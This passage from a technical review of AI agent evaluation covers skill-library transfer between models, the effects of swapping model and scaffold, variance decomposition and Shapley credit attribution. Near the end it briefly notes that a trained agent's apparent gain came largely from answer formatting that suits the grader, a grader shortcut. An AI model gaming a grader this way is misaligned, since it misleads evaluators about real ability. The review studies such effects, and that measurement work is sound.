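| gpt-oss-120b | 88.8 / 56.3 | 79.7 / 36.1 | 72.4 / 51.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 65.6 / 57.8 | 71.4 / 41.7 | 69.3 / 58.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.0 / 77.8 | 76.6 / 71.1 | 85.4 / 80.6 |

Each model beat its own baseline on both kinds of task with every borrowed library, which is good evidence that the libraries contain usable knowledge about the environment. Moll and colleagues also conclude that a weaker model gains more from a stronger model's library than from its own, and that the reverse does not hold. The scores on unfamiliar tasks support the first conclusion, since GPT-5.4's library was the best for all three models.

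The results on familiar tasks fit this pattern less well. gpt-oss-120b scored 12.8 points higher with its own library than with GPT-5.4's, and Gemini did best with the library from gpt-oss-120b, which had scored lower than Gemini without skills. "Stronger" is also ambiguous here, because GPT-5.4 without skills scored below Gemini on both kinds of task. Each transfer had three runs, and some scores varied widely. When other models used Gemini's libraries on unfamiliar tasks, the standard deviations were above 30 points, and Moll and colleagues draw no conclusion from those results.

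A wider comparison found no simple ranking of skill writers. In *SKILLGEN* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), six models each wrote one skill for each of four benchmarks by contrasting successful and failed runs. Every other model then used that skill on 100 held-out tasks, giving 120 cross-model comparisons. In 70% of them the borrowing model did at least as well as without the skill, and in 42% it gained more than 5 points. The best writer on average was Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, on ALFWorld and GPT-5.4-Nano on ScienceWorld.

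The 70% overstates the benefit, because Ma and colleagues counted skills that had failed their own checks as empty skills, which change nothing and so count as "at least as well". The other 30%, about 36 of the 120 transfers, lowered the score. The 42% is more informative, because a useless skill would appear to gain more than 5 points in only about one comparison in nine if a fifth of the tasks changed outcome between identical runs, as on AppWorld.

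In SkillCommit, the gain depended modestly on which model wrote the library. Qwen3.5-9B gained 26.3 points with the library from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model in its own family, and 20.8 with one from GPT-5.4. With only two library writers, the difference could reflect a shared style, a better set of corrections or chance, and He and Yang do not report the variation between runs across all their tasks.

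### Expert-written and self-generated skills

A human expert can also write the library, so that neither tested model wrote it. *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison on SkillsBench, a set of tasks in 11 fields where the quality of the skills often limits the result.

| Skills | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT 5.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 25.0 |
| Self-generated in one pass | 23.9 | 32.2 |
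| Written by humans | 44.5 | 44.8 |

Human-written skills added an average of 19.0 points for Opus and 19.8 for GPT 5.2. The two models ran in different scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, so the similar gains suggest that most of the benefit came from the text itself. On manufacturing tasks, however, the skills raised Opus from zero to 46.7% and left GPT 5.2 at zero.

The model wrote the self-generated skills from what it already knew, before attempting the task, so they don't test the effect of experience. They lowered Opus's score by 1.6 points and raised GPT 5.2's by 7.2. The rise suggests that writing out a procedure beforehand can help a model use its own knowledge. When an agent gains from a library it wrote, some of the gain may come from the writing step rather than from its experience.

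### When a borrowed library lowers the score

Yan and colleagues also copied three libraries written by Opus 4.6 to four weaker models: Haiku 4.5, Qwen 3 Coder, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large 3. The libraries from their own method, OpenSkill, and from Memento transferred well. With the AutoSkill library, the weaker models performed below their no-skill baseline. Yan and colleagues suggest that AutoSkill's skills are tied to the model that wrote them.

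Opus scored 24.7% with the AutoSkill library it wrote and 25.5% without skills, so a simpler explanation is that there was no gain to transfer. OpenSkill's success is weaker evidence of general skill than transfer to new tasks would be. OpenSkill researches each task on the web, writes skills for it and refines them by attempting the task without seeing the hidden tests. The borrowing models therefore received a stronger model's preparation for the exact tasks they were about to attempt.

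SkillCommit's comparison with rival methods contains a better example of a library that has little effect on the model that wrote it but harms another. On cipher puzzles, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 76.0% without skills and 73.3% with a library it had written using a method called SkillCAT. Qwen3.5-9B's score fell from 65.3% to 18.7% when it used skills that the larger model had written with SkillCAT.

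A change of environment can have a similar effect even if the model stays the same. Moll and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b frozen libraries from other benchmarks and tested it on FHIR-AgentBench, which asks questions about health records. The model scored 51.5% without skills and 45.7–48.3% with three transferred libraries. They attribute the drop to skills written for one way of calling tools, which produced malformed calls in an environment that used another. But one of the libraries came from DBBench, a non-clinical database benchmark included as a control, and it lowered the score about as much as the better of the two medical ones. Any irrelevant text might therefore have caused part of the loss. The results also vary enough between runs that the drops are uncertain.

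### Libraries adapted to one model

The wording of a skill can matter as much as its content. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, wrote the same principles for ALFWorld in concise, moderate and detailed versions and gave them to four sizes of Qwen3. The 4B model did best with the moderate version, the 14B and 32B models with the most detailed version, and the 8B model with no skills. The 8B model's records showed that it normally solved tasks in short, direct sequences of actions, and that the skills made it explore and deliberate more.

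Yu and colleagues then built MASA, which searches for a separate library for each model. A stronger model rewrites the skills, the target model tries them, and MASA keeps the versions that work best.

| Model | No skills (%) | Shared library (%) | Model-specific library (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1 | 20.0 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.1 | 25.0 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.9 | 42.1 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.4 | 41.4 | 65.7 |

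Judged by the shared library alone, transfer to the 8B model would have seemed to fail, but rewritten skills raised the model's score by 25.8 points over no skills. A negative G₂ therefore shows that this version of the library failed with this model, though the knowledge in it may still be useful. The smallest model gained least from its specific library, the reverse of the usual pattern. Yu and colleagues suggest that its limited ability restricts how much any instructions can help.

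The model-specific libraries went through a long search that the shared one did not, so the table does not isolate the value of matching a library to a model. When a stronger model rewrote the shared library once, using a description of the target model, the 8B model scored 27.1%, below its score without skills. Most of the improvement came only after repeated testing. A cleaner comparison would give each model the library that the search produced for another model. If the 8B model did nearly as well with the 14B model's library as with its own, the benefit would come from better skills in general.

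### The retention ratio

A retention ratio summarises a transfer in one number by dividing the borrower's gain by the writer's gain:

R = G₂ / G₁

A value of 1 means the borrower gained as many points as the writer, and 0 means nothing carried over. The table gives this value for some of the transfers above.

| Writer → borrower | Writer's gain (points) | Borrower's gain (points) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
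| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B → Qwen3.5-9B, four reasoning tasks | 26.2 | 26.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 → gpt-oss-120b, familiar medical tasks | 40.3 | 35.4 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 → Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, familiar medical tasks | 40.3 | 22.4 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o → Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 3.0 | 44.0 | 15 |

The last row shows the ratio's main weakness. GPT-4o gained only four tasks because it started near the maximum, so the ratio divides a large number by a small and noisy one. If GPT-4o had solved one fewer task with the library, R would have been about 20. A harmful library can also appear to have a retained benefit, because dividing one loss by another gives a positive number. This happened with AutoSkill, which lowered the scores of both Opus and the borrowers.

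The measured transfer also depends on the denominator. With GPT-5.4's library, Gemini gained 56% as much as GPT-5.4 did, but 130% as much as the 17.2 points it gained from the library it wrote for itself. The first figure compares one library's effect on two models, and the second compares two libraries' effects on one model. The 56% alone can make the transfer look poor, and reporting all four underlying scores avoids this.

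### Repairs, regressions and ablation inside a library

Any of these gains is a net figure. Ma and colleagues define a repair as a task that the agent failed without the skill and solved with it, and a regression as the reverse. For m tasks, each attempted with and without the skill,

net gain = (repairs − regressions) / m

Two libraries that repair the same number of failures can have different net gains. On 100 airline tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, He and Yang's library repaired 24 failures and broke no tasks that the model had previously solved, for a score of 96%. ExpeL, an older method that extracts rules from past runs, also repaired 24 but broke eight, for a score of 88%. When a library is transferred to another model, a net gain of zero could mean either that the model didn't use the library or that the library repaired and broke equal numbers of tasks.

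GRASP uses this distinction while it builds the library. It tests each proposed edit against the current library on 36 earlier tasks, a mix of past failures and successes, and accepts the edit only if the net gain is positive and regressions do not increase. With gpt-oss-120b, the full method reached 88.8% on MedAgentBench. A version that made one proposal at a time and accepted every one reached 40.1%, about the same as with no skills. The number of skills is also a poor guide to a library's value. When Guo and colleagues skipped the step that merges similar patterns, GPT-4o had 43 skills instead of five and solved 53.0% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 96.3% without skills.

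Experimenters can also ablate a finished library by estimating each skill's utility, splitting the library at the median, and rerunning the same tasks with the upper half, the lower half, the whole library and no skills. If the upper half alone produces the whole gain, the lower half adds nothing. If the agent does worse with the lower half than with no skills, those skills are harmful.

The utility estimates can mislead. An agent may call a skill mostly on hard tasks, so a useful skill can have a low success rate. If the estimates and the final comparison share tasks, luck will make the upper half look better than it is. Skills can also duplicate each other, as the Recuris developers suspected when removing subsets barely changed the score. In that case each half would keep most of the gain on its own, and removing only one half at a time would make both look dispensable.

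## How much does a score move when the base model or the scaffold is swapped?

The transfer experiments kept the scaffold fixed and moved learned state from one model to another. To measure what the model and the scaffold contribute, experimenters usually leave out learned state, swap the model, the scaffold or both, and compare the values of v(M, S, ∅), or v(M, S) for short.

### Locked and crossed designs

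In a locked design, every model runs in the same scaffold. Terminal-Bench does this with a scaffold named Terminus 2. The differences between scores then come from the models, but the ranking holds only for that scaffold.

In a crossed design, every model runs in every scaffold on the same tasks, with at least two models and two scaffolds. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) crossed five models with four scaffolds on three benchmarks, with no skills or memory beyond each scaffold's defaults. The table shows some of the results, as the share of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 that each model-scaffold pair solved.

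| | OpenHands (%) | PI (%) | Effect of changing the scaffold (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 30.2 | −27.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 60.3 | +11.1 |
| Effect of changing the model (points) | −7.9 | +30.2 | |

Claude leads by five tasks in OpenHands but trails by 19 in PI, so a team that tested with only one scaffold would judge the models differently depending on which it chose. With one scored run each, the five-task lead could be noise, but the 19-task deficit is much harder to explain that way.

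The best scaffold also changed with the benchmark for four of the five models. The fifth, Kimi K3, scored highest in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks. Models did not always do best in their own vendor's scaffold. For example, Claude scored highest in Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks, and GPT-6 Astra never scored highest in Codex.

### Model, scaffold and interaction terms

A crossed design lets experimenters divide the variation in scores into parts. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the score of model m in scaffold s on run r as

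y(m, s, r) = μ + α(m) + β(s) + γ(m, s) + ε(m, s, r)

- μ is the average over all models, scaffolds and runs.
- α(m) is the model effect, the distance between μ and the model's average over all scaffolds.
- β(s) is the scaffold effect, the distance between μ and the scaffold's average over all models.
- γ(m, s) is the interaction, which is whatever remains of the pair's average after adding μ, α(m) and β(s). A positive value means that this model and this scaffold do better together than their separate averages predict.
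- ε(m, s, r) is the distance between one run and its pair's average, which is evaluation noise.

If every pair has the same number of runs, the sums of squares for the terms add up to the total sum of squares, so each term accounts for a share of the total variation. With only one run per pair, the interaction γ cannot be separated from the noise ε, so noise is counted as interaction.

### The claim that the scaffold matters more

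*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks, and among frontier models of similar ability, the choice of scaffold often moves scores at least as much as the choice of model. The paper calls this the Binding Constraint Thesis. It reasons that the model sees only the context the scaffold builds and remembers nothing else between steps, so recovery from errors depends heavily on the scaffold. It concludes that leaderboards credit models with gains that scaffolds produced, and it calls for developers either to keep the scaffold fixed or to test each model with each scaffold and report the variances.

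Zhang and colleagues first cite public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in a standard scaffold named SEAL. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points, which is almost twice the 4.9-point range across the six models. The gaps they cite from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models and scaffolds on nine benchmarks, are larger. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of issues in SWE-Agent and 34% in the leaderboard's generalist scaffold, while GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%.

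These gaps, among the largest on record, are between a scaffold built for repairing software and a general one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that public scaffolds differ in many ways at once and come from teams with different budgets, so they also ran a controlled test.

One study tested three models with each of three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per pair and a limit of 50 steps. The minimal scaffold kept the whole history in context, passed on raw error messages and never retried a failed tool. The improved scaffold compressed the history, showed the model fewer tools and retried failures. The full scaffold added checks after each step, detection of repeated actions and rollback to an earlier state.

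| Model | Minimal (%) | Improved (%) | Full (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

For example, GPT-5.4 in the minimal scaffold scores 55.0, which is the overall average of 58.1 plus a model effect of 0.9, a scaffold effect of −4.9 and an interaction of 0.9.

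Zhang and colleagues found that the variance of a model's scores across the three scaffolds averaged 18.5 squared points, while the variance across models within a scaffold averaged 2.4. Their headline result is the ratio between the two, 7.8, which they do not claim is universal.

### What the ratio contains

Within one model, μ and α(m) are constant, so its scores vary between scaffolds only through β(s) + γ(m, s). The averaged scaffold variance therefore contains both the scaffold effect and the interaction. Likewise, the averaged model variance contains the model effect and the same interaction. Wang and colleagues prove this for any balanced grid. In the table above, the average squared terms are 0.6 for the model, 16.7 for the scaffold and 1.8 for the interaction, so the averaged scaffold variance is 16.7 + 1.8 = 18.5 and the averaged model variance is 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.4.

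Both averages include the interaction, so it never changes which is larger, but it pulls their ratio toward 1. Without the interaction, the scaffold effect is about 30 times the model effect, so the ratio of 7.8 understates the difference. If the interaction were large, the ratio would be close to 1 even if the two separate effects were very different.

A weaker version of the thesis is that the scaffold effect and the interaction together are larger than the model effect. It is weaker because it credits the whole interaction to the scaffold, although the interaction depends equally on the model.

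The choice of models and scaffolds matters more than this arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that scored within 0.8 points of each other on a coding leaderboard, so a small model effect was likely. They also included a deliberately bare scaffold. Without it, the ratio falls from 7.8 to 3.3. The scaffold still has the larger effect, but the lower ratio is closer to what a developer faces when choosing between two finished products.

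They also found that two models reversed order between two scaffolds in six of nine possible comparisons. Two of those reversals depend on Kimi K2.6 beating GPT-5.4 in the improved scaffold by one solved task in 200 attempts.

The thesis covers only models of similar ability. If "similar" means that the models score about the same, the model effect is small by definition and the thesis is close to a tautology. Zhang and colleagues admit that they have no independent test of similarity, because scaffolds also affect the leaderboards they used to judge it.

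### Larger grids

Wang and colleagues tested five open-weight models of 26 to 120 billion parameters in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, running each combination three times. The tasks cover clinical calculations, finding facts in long patient histories, clinical data processing and hospital administration in a browser. On average across the four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12% and noise for 18%.

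Changing the model moved scores more than changing the scaffold on all four tasks. The two effects were closest in the search through patient histories, where the averaged scaffold variance was 0.64 times the model variance. With only three of the five models, that ratio rose to 1.45, so the scaffold moved scores more than the model did.

Scaffolds' standings in *Harness-Bench* shifted between the benchmark's two editions. For the first, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran eight models in six scaffolds on 106 office, data and software tasks, once per combination. Each score was task completion multiplied by Claude Sonnet 4.6's rating of the agent's working process, or zero if there was any security violation. NanoBot had the highest average, 76.2, and OpenClaw the lowest, 52.4. Stronger models' scores varied less between scaffolds.

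For a later edition, Yao and colleagues wrote 300 tasks, stopped using a language model's rating, and ran ten models in seven scaffolds. Nanobot came last with 59.7, and OpenClaw scored 65.5, within a point of the leader. The tasks, scoring, models and scaffold versions all changed between editions, so the two tables don't show which change moved Nanobot from first to last.

The published scores for several grids can be decomposed in the same way. In the Terminal-Bench 4 and *Harness-Bench* rows, the interaction includes noise because each model-scaffold pair either ran each task once or had only its last run counted.

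| Grid | Models × scaffolds | Model (%) | Scaffold (%) | Interaction (%) | Noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 3 × 3 | 3 | 88 | 9 | in interaction |
| Wang and colleagues, medical tasks | 5 × 5 | 58 | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| Li and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4 | 5 × 4 | 88 | 2 | 10 | in interaction |
| Yao and colleagues, later edition, eight hosted models | 8 × 7 | 31 | 28 | 41 | in interaction |
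| Yao and colleagues, later edition, all ten models | 10 × 7 | 51 | 11 | 38 | in interaction |

The last two rows use the same 274 general tasks and the same scaffolds. Adding two weaker, self-hosted models cut the scaffold's share from 28% to 11%. Each percentage applies only to the set of models and scaffolds it was measured on.

The eight-model row also shows why the generous version of the thesis, which counts the interaction toward the scaffold, is a weak claim. The scaffold accounts for 28% of the variation there, the model for 31%, and their interaction for 41%. Adding the interaction to the scaffold's share gives 69%, but adding it to the model's share gives 72%.

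The model accounts for 88% of the variation in the Terminal-Bench 4 row, mostly because DeepSeek V4 Pro solved about 7% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra 54%. When only Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra are compared, the interaction between model and scaffold accounts for 46% of the variation and the model for 42%, so the 88% is of little use to a team choosing between those two.

Much of the interaction in *Harness-Bench* may be noise. If the score on a task typically varied by 25 points between identical runs, noise alone would produce about two thirds of the 41% in the eight-model row. Yao and colleagues checked for this by choosing the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks and testing the choice on others. Compared with using one scaffold for all models, this changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points. The share of tasks with full credit rose by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points,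 so matching scaffolds to models seems to help agents finish the last pieces of a task.

Other studies have found that scaffolds have little effect on success rates. Li and colleagues cite one in which the tokens used per solved task differed up to 40-fold between scaffolds while pass rates barely changed, and another in which scores varied more between models than between scaffolds. In their own results, cost also varied by scaffold. GPT-6 Astra solved 60.3% of the Terminal-Bench 4 tasks in PI at $4.66 per task, and 52.4% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94.

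### Why a model suits one scaffold

Records of individual runs explain some of the interaction. Li and colleagues found that models started almost all repairs themselves, so the outcome often depended on whether the scaffold returned an error in a form the model could use. OpenHands stops a run after several identical failed actions, which ended 55 runs. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 had repeatedly sent an edit command without its required content. PI sets no time limit on shell commands, and 34 runs hung on a command that never returned. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most commands, which helps explain why it did well in PI.

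Training can also fit a model to a scaffold. Li and colleagues cite a reinforcement learning method that trains a model inside existing scaffolds. It raised one model's score by 0.6 points in its developer's own scaffold and by 22.6 points in Codex.

Wang and colleagues built MH-Lab, a scaffold whose parts they can switch off one at a time. On the browser tasks, removing the plan displayed on every turn lowered the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B by 18 points and left that of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B unchanged. Removing the summaries of old history lowered their success rates by 17 and 39 points, respectively, because the full history overflowed the input limit and ended most runs. The researchers had lowered that limit so that summarising would happen often. In the commercial and open-source scaffolds with normal limits, it happened in only 2–5% of runs, so removing the summaries there would have had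 almost no effect.

Scaffolds can also differ mainly in whether the agent gives an answer. Wang and colleagues compared scaffolds on the calculation and patient-history questions, using only those the agent had answered in every scaffold. In eight of ten cases, the scores differed by 2 to 6 points. The share of runs that ended with an answer differed by up to 54 points.

### Separate ability scores for models and scaffolds

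Crossed grids are expensive, and public leaderboards contain only scattered combinations. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can work with such gaps. It estimates an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. For agents, the ability splits into two parts, and in the simplest version the probability of solving task i is

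P(solve i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ(M) + θ(S) − b(i)))

where θ(M) is the ability of the model, θ(S) that of the scaffold, and b(i) the difficulty of the task.

*Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies a statistical model with separate abilities for base models and scaffolds to Terminal-Bench 2.0 results, which cover 38 base models in 112 model-scaffold combinations. As a check, it re-estimates the base models' abilities from only the runs in the Terminus 2 scaffold, so scaffold differences cannot affect them. The two sets of estimates have a correlation of 0.974.

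This support is weaker than it looks because the Terminus 2 runs are also part of the full data, so the two estimates share evidence. The researchers add that the average model appeared in only about three scaffolds, which left little for the split to explain and may account for the high correlation. The simple version also adds the two abilities without an interaction term, so the model with the higher θ(M) comes out ahead in every scaffold. The formula therefore could not reproduce the reversal between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

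### GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions, in which the agent has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds in September 2026. In the Standard harness, which is the same for all vendors, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The table gives the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

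| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The best scores, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the adapter, come from different reasoning effort settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold. At equal effort, swapping the scaffold changed the score by 36 to 80 points. Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the adapter, but the adapter's scores were too close to 100% to show a difference if there was one.

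Press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. In the Standard harness, Astra beat Sol by 54.9 points. The other 37.2 points of the apparent gain came from the change of scaffold and effort setting. The technology news site TNW had also printed the comparison, and corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

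The adapter's features may have helped the older model less. In July, OpenAI had reported the effect of retaining reasoning and condensing conversations in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), using Sol as its example. If Sol's 7.8% also tripled, the change would have added about 16 points to its score, less than half of what it added to Astra's.

ARC Prize now reports both results and treats them as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter measures a model with the context management its vendor designed for it.

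### Memories that an earlier model wrote

None of these grids includes learned state, but a deployed agent usually has some when its developer replaces the model, and the new model then uses notes that the old one wrote. If L₀ is those notes, the user's gain from the upgrade is v(M₁, S, L₀) − v(M₀, S, L₀), while a benchmark with an empty store measures v(M₁, S, ∅) − v(M₀, S, ∅). The first minus the second equals the points the notes add for the new model minus the points they add for the old one. If the notes add 8 points for the old model and 3 for the new one, the user gains 5 points less from the upgrade than the benchmark suggests.

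Notes that correct a habit of the old model can lose their value in an upgrade, but notes about the environment should keep more of theirs. *Battery-Sim-Agent* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adjusts the parameters of a battery simulator until its output matches measurements. Before the main task, the agent changes parameters at random and records the effects, for example that a thicker negative electrode raises capacity but makes the simulation fail at high charging rates. That rule describes the simulator, so if the old model inferred it correctly, it also holds for a new model.

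The closest evidence on what happens in practice comes from transferred skill libraries, which usually helped the recipient but sometimes lowered its score. After an upgrade, the new model keeps editing what it inherited, which did not happen in those transfers, so experimenters should save a copy of L₀ before the switch.

A fifth configuration tests whether to keep the old notes. The new model starts with an empty store, works through the same learning tasks and writes its own state, L₁. The experimenter then compares v(M₁, S, L₁) with v(M₁, S, L₀). If the score with L₁ is higher, rebuilding the store is better than carrying it over, but the developer can rebuild it only if the earlier tasks are still available.

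## How is credit divided when components work only together?

An agent's memory can help one model more than another, so the credit each component gets for a gain depends on which one the experimenter adds or removes first. In an invented example, a company tests an agent with the old and new base models, each with and without accumulated memory, and keeps the scaffold the same.

| | Without memory | With memory | Effect of memory (points) |
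|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 45% | +5 |
| New model | 50% | 70% | +20 |
| Effect of new model (points) | +10 | +25 | |

The agent gained 30 points in total. Removing the memory from today's agent lowers its score by 20 points, and going back to the old model lowers it by 25, so the two losses add up to 45. Adding only the memory to the old agent raises its score by 5 points, and adding only the new model raises it by 10, so the two gains add up to 15.

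The discrepancy comes from the interaction, the part of the gain that appears only when both changes are present:

interaction = v(both) − v(memory only) − v(new model only) + v(neither) = 70 − 45 − 50 + 40 = 15

Adding only one of the changes to the old agent misses the interaction between them. Removing either change from the new agent loses the whole interaction, so summing the two performance losses counts it twice. PAST-Bench's Hermes+ showed a similar pattern on update tasks, where its five mechanisms together widened the gap more than any one of them did.

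Two components can also do the same job. Suppose the old agent scores 40%, either a new model or added notes alone raises it to 60%, and both together raise it to 62%, perhaps because the new model can already carry out the procedures in the notes without reading them. The interaction is 62 − 60 − 60 + 40 = −18 points. Removing either component lowers the score by only 2 points, so each seems to contribute little, but removing both lowers it by 22.

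*RPMS* (2026), a study of agents on the household tasks in ALFWorld, used this four-cell design with written rules and a memory of 233 entries. With Llama 3.1 8B, the agent solved 48 of 134 tasks with neither component. Rules alone raised the success rate by 14.9 percentage points, and rules and memory together raised it by 23.9, so memory added 9.0 points for an agent that already had the rules. The interaction is 9.0 minus whatever memory adds without the rules, so calculating it requires the memory-only cell.

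### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, averages a component's contribution over every order in which the components could be added. Two components have two possible orders:

| Order | Memory's contribution | Model's contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory first | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Model first | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Shapley value | 12.5 | 17.5 | 30 |

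In the second example, each component adds 20 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so each has a Shapley value of 11. Shapley values always add up to the total gain, but the drops in score from removing each component generally don't, and neither do the gains from adding each one alone.

Three components have six orders. Write v(A) for the score when the components in A are new and the rest are old. The learned state L then has the Shapley value

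φ(L) = ⅓[v(L) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(M,L) − v(M)] + ⅙[v(S,L) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(M,S,L) − v(M,S)]

L comes first in two of the six orders and last in two, so each of those positions has a weight of ⅓. In the other two orders it comes second, once after the model and once after the scaffold.

### The interaction terms underneath

A Shapley value compresses a longer list of numbers, the Möbius terms, into one. The term for a single component is what it gains alone. The term for a pair is the pair's gain minus the two single terms, which is the interaction calculated above. The term for three components is whatever gain remains after subtracting all the single and pair terms. In general,

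m(A) = Σ (−1)^(|A| − |B|) v(B), summed over every subset B of A

where |A| is the number of components in A. All the terms together add up to the total gain, and the Shapley value divides each one equally among its members.

The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among its members, because the interaction appears only when the last member is added, and each member is last in an equal share of the possible orders. Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, uses this relationship to show that two methods of dividing credit in climate science are the same. In one of Jansma's examples, three factors gain 1, 2 and 3 points alone, each pair gains an extra point, and all three together gain one more, for a total of 10. The first factor's Shapley value is 1 + ½ + ½ + ⅓ = 2⅓, which is its own point plus half of each of its two pair interactions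 and a third of the three-way interaction.

Removing that factor from the full system lowers the score by 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 points, because every term that includes it disappears. A Shapley value therefore does not predict the effect of removing a factor. In the company's example, memory's Shapley value is 12.5 points, but adding memory to the old model raises the score by 5 points and removing it from the new model lowers the score by 20.

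A component's Shapley value can differ greatly from the effect of removing it from the full system. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components (tools, reasoning, reflection, memory and planning) with an 8-billion-parameter model. On 100 school mathematics problems, planning had a Shapley value of −5.7 points, but removing it from the full system raised accuracy from 24% to 42%, about three times the gain its Shapley value suggests. With 100 problems, both accuracy figures are uncertain by 8 to 10 points. Memory had a Shapley value of +1.5 points on these problems and −1.6 on HotpotQA, so the sign of a small Shapley value can depend on the tasks.

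### A reasoning role that gains nothing alone

*CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) applied these tools to changes within a base model. The researchers studied agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia, before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes. Only the weights changed, and the researchers wanted to know which part of the agent's behaviour produced the gain.

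The researchers divided everything the model writes into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and writing the final answer. The trained and untrained models then produced each run together. Each wrote the text for its assigned roles, continuing from whatever the other had written, while the search engine responded live. The researchers tested all 16 ways of assigning the roles to the two models on the same 1,000 questions.

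The table shows results for two of the agents on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The values are in percentage points of answers that exactly match the reference. The losses from removing components are calculated by adding up the published Möbius terms.

| Role | Llama-3.2-3B: gain alone | Shapley value | Loss if removed | Qwen2.5-3B Instruct: gain alone | Shapley value | Loss if removed |
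|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | +0.1 | 10.3 | 25.7 | +11.0 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| Decision | −2.5 | 5.8 | 19.4 | +6.2 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Query | +2.4 | 4.8 | 11.4 | +3.6 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Answer | +7.0 | 10.8 | 17.8 | +13.8 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| Sum | 7.0 | 31.7 | 74.3 | 34.6 | 19.5 | 14.1 |

Training raised the Llama agent's score by 31.6 points (the Shapley column differs by rounding). Adding only the trained model's reasoning to the untrained agent gained almost nothing, so an experimenter who tested each role alone would have dismissed reasoning. But replacing that reasoning in the trained agent with the untrained model's would lose four fifths of the gain. The largest pair term, +8.8, is for reasoning and the decision to search or answer.

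The Qwen agent shows the opposite pattern. Its roles' separate gains add up to 34.6 points, but together the roles gained only 19.5, and all six pair terms were negative. Different roles seem to have fixed many of the same failures.

Higher-order interaction terms are noisier than the Shapley values. Chandradevan and colleagues report that scores vary by about one point between identical runs. A four-way term adds and subtracts all 16 scores, so if each varied independently by a point, the term would vary by about four. The four-way terms of +2.8 for Llama and −4.1 for Qwen could therefore be noise. The +8.8 term combines only four scores, so it would vary by about two points, much less than its size.

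The division of credit also depends on the grader. In a larger Qwen agent, the answer role received 38% of the gain under exact matching and −5% under a more lenient score. Most of its apparent contribution came from better answer formatting, similar to the grader shortcuts Zeng and colleagues found.

### Adding components one at a time

A design that needs fewer runs adds components in a single order and credits each with the rise in score that follows. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *OpenVLHarness* with a scaffold that gives image-reading models tools for detecting objects, searching the web and running code. They tested two sizes of Qwen3-VL on 22 benchmarks and averaged the scores over four domains. The "capability layer" in the table gives the model clear tool interfaces and turns raw outputs into readable images and text.

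| Configuration | 8B score | Step | 32B score | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 37.1 | | 41.3 | |
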